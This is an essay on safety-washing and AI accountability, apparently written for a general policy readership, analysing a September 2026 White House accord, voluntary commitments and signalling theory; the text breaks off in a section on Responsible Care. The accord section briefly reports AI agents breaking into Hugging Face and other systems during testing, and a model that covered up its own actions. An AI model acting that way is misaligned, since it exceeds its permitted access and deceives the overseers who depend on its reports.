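# Safety-washing and Symbolic AI Governance: How Collaboration Announcements Can Create the Appearance of Accountability

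## What safety-washing means and what accountability requires

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety. Among other things, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts test new models before release, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. More companies joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen signatories on the eight commitments. No law required these promises, and the text named no penalty for breaking them.

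A collaboration announcement is a statement in which several companies, or companies and a government, say they will work together on safety. Critics describe some of these announcements as safety-washing, which means giving a misleading impression that a product, project or organisation is safer, or more serious about safety, than it is. Defenders see such announcements as first steps. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londono (2026) calls a voluntary framework between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, while noting that other questions remain open. Telling a first step from safety-washing requires knowing what the term covers and what real oversight would include.

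### The word and its two meanings

The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the older term for companies that misleadingly present themselves or their products as good for the environment. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI safety research. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its upkeep and has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl traced the figures to a book hostile to Chevron and warned that they might mislead, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Scholl argued that the same thing had begun to happen in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field attracted money and attention, more people gained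 a reason to present their projects as alignment work. One new company planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do harm.

Scholl probably did not coin the word, though the evidence for its use in 2018 is one person's memory. A commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing "safety-washing" often while working in AI ethics that year. Scholl replied that a search of LessWrong and Google before publication had turned up little, and jacquesthibs supposed that the earlier conversations had taken place on Twitter and Slack. It is also unclear how much Scholl's post helped the word spread. One reader, reviewing the post later, reported using the term at least every week or two over the past year but did not know whether the habit came from the post. Scholl also noted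 that a similar post followed on the Effective Altruism Forum within months.

In Scholl's AI example, a company misleadingly presents research that makes AI more capable as research that makes it safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how easily this can happen. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on tests that researchers used to measure safety. On MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. The ability tests correlated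 with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looked at least as much like an ability test as the real ones did. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then report the rise as progress on safety.

Those models are now old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the underlying problem remains. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

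Safety-washing can also mean that companies or governments present weak oversight as strong, and this is the meaning that matters for joint announcements. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted technology companies and world leaders at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. Three weeks later, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the summit was coming to look like safety-washing. Dobbe's main reason was that companies' in-house methods act on the model, whereas safety engineers in aviation and nuclear energy study the whole system in which software operates. Those engineers have long known that making software more reliable does not necessarily make it safer. By gathering around the companies' methods, world leaders gave them a legitimacy that Dobbe thought they had not earned.

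Dobbe also distrusted certification, citing the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanuts were covered by a certification system. When tests started coming back positive for salmonella, the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest until they got a negative result, and the company reused old negative results to hide new positive ones. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. Dobbe concluded that certification could never resolve the safety problems of the most advanced AI models. The peanut case supports a narrower conclusion. The certificate was worthless because the company controlled the tests, and a different testing arrangement could fix that.

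By 2026 the term had reached the general press. That September, Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, a column in a Turkish business newspaper, applied it to company leaders' warnings about their own technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for slower growth in AI capabilities and proposed a three-stage plan. He committed Anthropic on its own to only the first stage, placing independent evaluators inside the company, while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The columnist argued that admitting a danger can give a company licence to keep producing it, because listeners take the admission as proof of responsibility. The column judged companies by how much growth, speed and profit they will give up to reduce the risks they describe, a test that Anthropic, like any other company, could pass or fail.

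### Greenwashing, ethics washing and AI washing

Greenwashing involves misleading claims about the environment, as with Chevron's butterflies, while ethics washing involves misleading claims about moral principles. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) links ethics washing to the work of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and more broadly to ethics documents that are not legally binding. The worry was that such documents would make companies and governments look ethical while they went on using AI unethically. A rival term coined in 2018, "machinewashing", appears in MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI*, where it means publicity that creates an illusion of positive change "without the verifiable reality".

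AI washing differs from the other terms because the company exaggerates the technology itself. *Companies are increasingly AI washing*, in The Week, cites the New York State Bar Association's example of firms that repackage regression models and Excel-based tools as artificial intelligence. Some writers use the term more broadly. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, includes announcing partnerships mainly for their symbolic value and publishing responsible-AI principles with no means of carrying them out. Both practices are very close to the second meaning of safety-washing.

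The difference between ethics washing and safety-washing is partly one of vocabulary, and the vocabulary has changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. In the paper's account, ethics washing happens when ethics becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint. If OpenAI treated safety the same way, it would be safety-washing, but word counts can't show whether it does.

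### What accountability requires

To call oversight weak, one needs some idea of what strong oversight would include. The everyday sense of "accountability" is not much help, because it is mostly a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must account for its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

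Bovens's definition of accountability can cover voluntary initiatives, because it allows the obligation to be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and they can come from a body other than the one that investigates. An ombudsman, for example, investigates and recommends, while parliament applies the pressure. In the peanut case, the certifiers failed and a criminal court imposed the consequences. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. Otherwise the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is not enough either, because a company may explain itself to the public without any particular body having the job of examining the explanation.

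The 2023 commitments meet part of this list. The actors are known by name, and the companies gave explanations of a sort in blog posts and reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies also disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet each commitment, which would strengthen the first half of the relationship. The second half is weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because companies revise them unilaterally and no outside mechanism responds when internal safety governance breaks down. Its main example is OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved its superalignment team, a group working on the control of AI systems more capable than people. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism came into play.

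The press reported these events widely, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so the commitments did not leave the companies wholly unaccountable. But OpenAI could choose whether to answer the press, and Bovens doubts that informal public scrutiny usually amounts to full accountability, since there is often no clearly defined body to which the actor must report and often no power to judge and sanction.

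A 1977 theory from the sociology of organisations offers one explanation for why a company would explain itself in public but leave out whatever could hurt it. Organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper, such as safety departments and published policies, because these bring legitimacy, and with it money and protection from criticism. The structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep formal policy separate from daily practice, which sociologists call decoupling. The policy stays published while staff do what the work demands, and managers avoid inspection because it would make the gap public. A no-smoking sign, for example, helps protect an owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the ban. Outsiders tend to cooperate because accepting a certificate is easier than checking it.

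If the theory is right, joint announcements should state many principles but provide for little inspection. The theory does not imply fraud, though. People who commit themselves publicly may work harder in private to keep their promises, which is one of the better arguments for pledges.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers and generative AI, also attributes ethics washing to the failure to turn high-level principles into regular practice, not to publishing them. This failure can occur even without cynical executives, when employees have misaligned incentives or work in roles that nobody has properly defined or resourced.

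Checking a company's commitments against the policies, boards and audits it has in place can miss decoupling. Elsayed's example of an ethics pledge with "no policy, board, or audits" behind it suggests such a check, but Elsayed offers no formula and says that researchers still lack consistent criteria for identifying AI washing or its degree. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and describes cases in which oversight bodies exist but lose influence because of competition. Deadlines shorten, reviewers can advise but cannot stop a release, and responsibility is divided among legal, policy and engineering teams. A count of policies, boards and audits would show nothing missing at such a company. Frimpong worked from public documents and reports, which are weak evidence of what happened in any given decision, so the comparison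 is better as a description of the mechanism than as a verdict on the four companies.

### Kinds of collaboration announcement

Joint safety announcements about AI come in five main kinds.

- Pledges to a government: companies promise certain conduct to an administration, as in the 2023 commitments and the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.
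- Industry forums: companies create a standing body to share research and information, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.
- Proposed self-regulatory bodies: companies would run or fund an organisation that sets rules for them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports talks on one between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
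- Mutual testing: competitors examine one another's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.
- Intergovernmental declarations: states issue a joint text, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, and companies sometimes add promises of their own, as they did at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The kind of announcement does not determine whether accountability follows, but each kind has typical gaps. Members of industry forums mostly discuss what to do next. Bovens calls this consultation or participation, and reserves "accountability" for explaining past conduct to someone who can judge it. When companies test each other, the tester is well informed and has a commercial reason to find faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because the other company will test it in return. The tester can do little beyond publishing its findings.

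A self-regulatory body could in principle supply every part of an accountability relationship. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government regulator. A body with the same name and purpose but without those powers would be an industry forum.

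### Intent and measurement

"Washing" sounds like an accusation of deceit, but outsiders cannot know executives' motives. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing of their own most advanced models. Experts told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before they hoped to list on the stock market. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither the experts' suspicion nor the companies' replies can establish a motive, and there may well have been more than one. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest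 problem*, describes many views about AI safety as "very genuinely held" but also sees large commercial interests at work.

Scholl had already written that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels surely come from people who care, and that the signs probably do a little good. A commenter on the post, who had left a well-paid job for a traineeship in AI policy at the European Parliament, argued that washing also fools the people who do it, who come to believe that they are contributing when they are not. If sincere people can create a misleading impression, we should compare the impression an announcement gives with the facts instead of asking for proof of intent.

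Dropping the requirement of intent makes a charge of safety-washing easier to bring, but accusers may then gain the same unearned credit as the accused. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can become a way of obscuring our own responsibility for the values embodied in these systems. The remedy is to ask accusers for evidence too.

One objection to the term "safety-washing" is that an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody agrees on what would make an advanced AI system adequately safe. The term would then be little more than a way to attack people with different research priorities. The premise that there is no agreed standard has some support. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that the concept of safety AI safety researchers believe they use differs from the one they apply in practice, for example to work on algorithmic bias and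 misinformation. If specialists use the concept this inconsistently, outsiders can hardly show that a company has fallen short of "safety" as such.

However, the contrast with the environment is weaker than it looks, because environmental claims became checkable when people built the means to check them. *Unmitigated?* (2026) describes climate reporting as becoming useful in stages, starting with systematic measurement, followed by a common framework and then legal mandates. On this account, AI is at the stage before the common framework. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and neither did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

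More important, much can be checked without agreeing on how safe is safe enough. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to classify what British companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. Mentions of AI risk had grown steeply, but most of the increase was text without specific mechanisms, controls or targets. Substantive disclosures had barely grown, and 4.3% of reports in 2025 contained them. This method can't show whether a company has the controls it describes, but a specific description at least gives an inspector something to look for.

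Suppose a group of companies jointly announces that independent experts test its models before release. Outsiders can find out who chose and paid the experts, how long before release the testing began, whether the experts could publish their findings, and whether a bad result could have delayed the release, even if they never agree on whether the models are safe. If the companies picked the testers, gave them two days and kept the findings private, the announcement misled its readers, regardless of what the companies intended or how safe the models turned out to be.

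Making checkable claims can also become a ritual. In a comment on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, who later co-authored the benchmark study, recommended a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Another commenter, recalling university ethics forms, expected researchers to fill it in just before the deadline and feared it would increase safety-washing by pushing people with nothing to say about safety to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers were already making such claims to funders in conversation, tailored to the listener, and that written answers to fixed questions give critics something specific to challenge. This reply is persuasive as long as someone with the time and standing to challenge the answers does so. Otherwise, the questionnaire only creates the appearance of accountability.

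Safety-washing, then, is best understood as a misleading impression about safety or oversight, and a charge of it should rest on claims about process that outsiders can check. Another commenter on Scholl's post observed that washing works mainly on people who are not paying much attention or who have a reason to believe it. A voter who sees the headline and the row of chief executives may mistake a pledge for a regulation, though a lawyer who reads "voluntary" and "intend to" will not. Public announcements are meant to reach the public, so the voter's reading is the fairer standard. It also protects modest announcements, because companies that promise only to meet and talk, and say so in the headline, mislead nobody, even if their models are dangerous and no one is checking them.

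## What the White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to do

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is one page long, so a reader can check what each clause obliges a company to do.

The accord followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, entered computers they were not supposed to. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). By mid-September Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI development should slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Late that month OpenAI dropped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had covered up its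 own actions. A week before the signing, Trump was still calling the reports of misbehaving agents a hoax (Sanger, 2026). On September 29 he hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch, and six of them signed: chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

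Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he pitched the idea at that dinner and then drafted the document. If those reports are right, the head of Meta wrote the obligations that his company and its competitors would take on. The obligations may still be good ones, since the people who run the laboratories know what is practicable, but a page that six rivals can all sign within about a week is unlikely to contain much that any of them found hard to accept. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026), but Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch and did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs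 met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

### The four layers

The accord opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that the accord says companies "should" do these things. That wording recommends the measures but does not oblige anyone to adopt them. The signatories make a promise only near the end of the page, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

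The September text set no deadline for any layer and no consequence for a company that falls short. The remaining questions for each layer are what a company must do and who judges whether it has done so.

As part of its internal controls, each company promises to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance whom Nautilus cited, observed that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them. A company whose staff read a sample of its agents' work each week could call its controls robust, and so could one whose software monitored every action and could stop an agent. The promise is mostly to monitor, and no clause sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold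 back its release.

This layer also contains the accord's only promise about how models will behave, that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Taken literally, the clause is demanding, because another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would breach it whatever precautions the company had taken. But nobody outside the company is responsible for declaring a breach. The signatories also did not promise to report incidents to anyone, although some American states have begun to require such reports.

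Each company must also "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The page doesn't list the team's powers, so a company could satisfy this clause with a team like the reviewers in Frimpong's comparison (discussed above) who could advise but not stop a release.

An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are sufficient. If a company decided to check one in every ten thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, and did so, an auditor would correctly report that the control was operating as intended, even if that rate was too low. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes a broader complaint from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, that companies could "define what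 counts as safety".

Even a narrow audit has some value, because controls often fail in use. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives asked for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. An auditor who compared the company's procedures with what staff were doing might have caught this decoupling, which is the kind of failure such an audit is suited to find.

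The signatories did not say who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see or who outside the company may read the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The four layers also contain no promise to let outside experts work alongside the companies' developers and raise the alarm if something goes wrong, although Sanger wrote that the companies had promised this. Anthropic and OpenAI had each made that promise separately, a few weeks earlier. When announcements come this close together, readers can easily attribute a promise made by two companies to all six.

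Finally, each company must designate an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is the closest the accord comes to Bovens's idea of a forum, because directors can question staff, judge the answers and ultimately remove executives. However, the directors belong to the company they are judging, and the accord does not require them to tell anyone else what they learn. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories also declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Directors can base that confidence on the reports they receive, but the public will know only that the reports exist unless a company chooses to publish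 them.

### Regular meetings and a law "over time"

Two further sentences concern more than the individual company. In one, the signatories agree to meet regularly "to establish standards and best practices". The companies to be audited would therefore also write the standards. Bovens would class such meetings as consultation.

The promise to meet may still matter a good deal because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow waiver from the government before they could agree to slow down together, and a lawsuit already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of conspiring to hold back their products. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says the promise could be the most important part of the document if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. *White House Announces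 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns instead that the promise might raise antitrust concerns. The law firm's caution seems the safer guide, since a document with no legal weight is a poor defence against a private lawsuit.

The other sentence reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring point out that this does not support legislating now. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

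The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) was firmer about the law than the 2026 accord. The companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which treats regulation as the expected next step. They also promised internal and external testing before release, whereas nothing in the 2026 accord is tied to the release of a model. But the accord's audit of controls and board committee are more specific than the general references to outside oversight in 2023, which, as PBS noted then, gave no detail about who would do the auditing.

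### What was new, and for whom

Several commentators thought the companies had promised little they were not already doing. Sanger wrote that many of the executives were already taking the steps in the accord. Rugaber and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or had previously committed to them, but did not say which company had taken which. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the commitments do not appear to go much further than existing ones.

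Earlier public promises partly support this. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to independent evaluators. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing, and Nvidia signed later that year. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were also among the 16 companies that made a pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. In that pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised internal accountability and governance frameworks, with people and resources assigned to them, so an internal safety team is hard to call new.

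The outside auditor was probably newer for xAI, which had not signed in 2023. An audit of controls may also have been new for Google and Meta, since it differs from testing a model. Neither earlier pledge called for a board committee, though a company may have had one anyway. The accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it is unclear how much it requires of Nvidia, which is known chiefly for its chips.

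A list of earlier promises can't settle how much the accord adds, because the companies may not have kept them. The accord adds little if they kept their 2023 commitments, and might add a lot if they didn't, though in that case there is also less reason to expect them to keep the accord.

The clearest change was in the government's position. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose supporters want slower AI development. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until early 2026, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but after the lunch he praised the companies for accepting "external audits". The president had now put his signature to the idea of outside evaluation, which would make it a little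 more awkward for the administration to abandon it later.

### A start, or a substitute

Pichai called the accord "historic and consequential". Zuckerberg more modestly called it "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did. Sacks argued that it was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Xi's visit the week before supported his doubts about such an agreement, as it had produced only a plan for experts from both countries to begin talking. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

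Amodei sounded less settled than the others. Minutes after signing, he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, had just explained the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra by saying that for anything regarding safety "there's a trade-off". Jain's remark is more useful for judging a pledge, since keeping a promise requires giving something up only when there is a trade-off.

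Weatherall called the accord "deeply unimpressive", and Jeannie Paterson, at the University of Melbourne, feared that companies left to regulate themselves might adopt "only minimal safeguards". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of generative AI, summed up the text as an agreement not to be regulated, not to give the public a voice, and to ask for trust. The first part overstates what the companies signed, because the text leaves room for a law. But Marcus correctly pointed out that the accord contains nothing about slowing development, although two weeks earlier several of the same companies had been calling for a slowdown.

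Ben Buchanan's criticism deserves particular attention because he helped write the 2023 pledge. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins and has consulted for Anthropic and other companies. He told Sanger that the Biden administration knew in 2023 that voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed up with an executive order. Like Zuckerberg, Buchanan treats a voluntary pledge as a beginning, but they differ over whether the government has to supply the next step. The 2023 case is awkward for both of them, because the government did supply a next step and Trump later overrode it.

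### The December deadlines

After the 2026 accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published a set of dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and the table compares them with the four layers.

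| Layer | What is due | Who judges it | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Internal team, auditor and board committee | Definitions of "robust" and "alignment" |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Board committee | A list of its powers |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Board committee, which receives the reports | A date for finishing; any duty to publish |
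| Board committee | A meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Nobody named | Any duty to report outside the company |

The dates are an improvement. In September a company could have put off all four layers indefinitely without breaking its word, but by February 2027 that will no longer be true. The board committee also has the more definite task of reviewing the company's "compliance with the Accord", though the wording is softer there than elsewhere. The companies committed to having minimum standards in place but only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

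The order of the dates also limits what the first review can find. A company may hire its auditor on 31 December, a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A committee that meets on the last day of January would then have standards at most a few weeks old and, most likely, no audit report. It could confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but it would know very little about whether any of them work.

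There is still no penalty, but a body outside the companies is now asking about their progress. Members of the force can ask why a company missed a date, and the White House can say publicly that the company missed it. Bovens would count such a statement as a possible consequence, though an informal one, and it depends on an administration that wants to be seen supporting the industry.

The roadmaps are the only item the companies must announce, so they will be the first thing outsiders can check. From 1 January, anyone can compare the six roadmaps and see which companies name their auditor, say what the internal team may stop, and give a date for the first audit report. A company that includes these details could close several of the gaps in the table without waiting for the other five or for a law.

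## What joining a voluntary initiative shows about a company

Until the six roadmaps appear, the clearest evidence of how each company will treat the accord is its leader's signature. People tend to read a signature as a good sign, but its value as evidence depends on who else would have signed, and especially on whether a company that intended to change nothing would have signed too.

Outsiders can't directly see how seriously a company takes safety, so they look for actions that reveal it. Economists call this a signalling problem. Michael Spence, who worked out the theory in 1973, used education as his main example. An employer can infer from a degree that a candidate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find degrees harder to get.

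### When joining is evidence

Suppose 100 of 200 companies are serious about safety. An outsider who knows only this should put the chance that a given company is serious at 50%. If 95 of the serious companies and 90 of the others join a new initiative, 51% of its 185 members are serious, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the fact that a company joined. If the terms had been demanding enough that only 20 of the unserious companies joined along with the same 95 serious ones, 83% of the 115 members would be serious.

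This is Bayes' theorem. Let p be the initial probability that a company is serious, s the share of serious companies that join and u the share of unserious ones that join. The probability that a member is serious is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u).

How much joining shows about a company depends on the ratio of s to u, which is barely above 1 when 90 unserious companies join and nearly 5 when 20 do. Knowing that every responsible company in the industry has signed is not enough to judge this, because a list of members doesn't show which companies the terms would have put off.

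With the same numbers, only 15 companies stay out when almost everyone joins, and 5 of them are serious, so an outsider's estimate of the chance that a non-member is serious falls from 50% to 33%. Staying out of an easy initiative therefore reveals more than joining it, assuming the companies are otherwise alike. They rarely are. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord, but a company may refuse because its lawyers dislike the text or because the text hardly applies to it.

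The number of unserious companies that join depends on what membership costs them and what they gain from it. Suppose membership brings any company goodwill worth $10 million. If joining takes only a signature and a few meetings, at a cost of $1 million, both serious and unserious companies will join. If members must also let an outside examiner delay a product, a serious company that already works this way might pay $3 million in all, while an unserious one might pay $40 million in new staff and late products. Only the serious company would then gain by joining. Membership distinguishes serious companies from unserious ones only if it costs serious companies less than they gain and unserious companies more than they gain. That is harder to arrange when a company with a bad record gains more from membership than one with a good record.

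Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, translate Spence's theory into requirements for an industry programme. The rules must make membership too burdensome for poor performers but still worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members follow the rules. Customers, regulators or activists must also be able to reward or punish individual companies, or a member gains nothing by standing out.

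An initiative can pass this test and still achieve nothing. In the example, the serious company has little extra to do because it was already doing the work, so its membership is good evidence about the company but not evidence that the initiative improved anything. An easy initiative can also fail the test and still do some good, if it draws in careless companies and attending its meetings gradually shames them into doing better.

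### Adverse selection, free riding and exit

When a voluntary initiative has no demanding rules, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join. Insurers see the same pattern, which they call adverse selection, when the people most eager to buy a policy are those who expect to claim on it, as is often the case. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership of an industry programme as a kind of insurance. In a lawsuit, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice, and after an accident it can cite its membership as proof that it cared. This protection also gives it less reason to spend money on safety, which economists call moral hazard.

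Companies may be tempted to free ride by staying out of a voluntary programme, because if it improves the industry's reputation, companies outside it benefit too. Similarly, Jennifer Nash writes in a chapter for the National Academies that a firm can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it, so an association that starts policing its members risks losing them.

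Because members are free to leave, an association also can't enforce a penalty greater than the value of membership. A company that values its membership at $10 million will pay a fine of $5 million but leave over a fine of $15 million. Expulsion is the most that an association can threaten, and it leaves the company as free as before. King and Lenox note that American antitrust law also often restricts competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement.

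### Why competitors act together anyway

There are many industry programmes, although on this reasoning there should be very few. Nash's explanation is that environmental codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments regard as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. In such an industry, a company's reputation depends partly on its competitors. Barnett and King point out that when contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of all salad products suffered.

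On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied how the disaster affected other chemical companies by examining 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected course over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it reduced them by about 1.1%. A company with a spotless record could now lose 1% of its value because of a fire at a competitor's plant, which gave it a reason to care about the competitor's safety.

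After the industry launched a joint safety programme, the loss that one company's accident caused other companies became negligible. Barnett and King found that the passage of time since Bhopal did not explain the change. The benefit came from investors reacting less severely to accidents at member companies. When another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. Free riders therefore got the full benefit, and investors don't seem to have treated membership as a sign of a safer company.

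Barnett and King attribute the milder reaction mainly to communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the trade association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond quickly to emergencies. Some of this probably made people safer, but some of it could have calmed investors without any change at the plants. King and Lenox had already warned that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception instead of the problem.

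### Responsible Care

The members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

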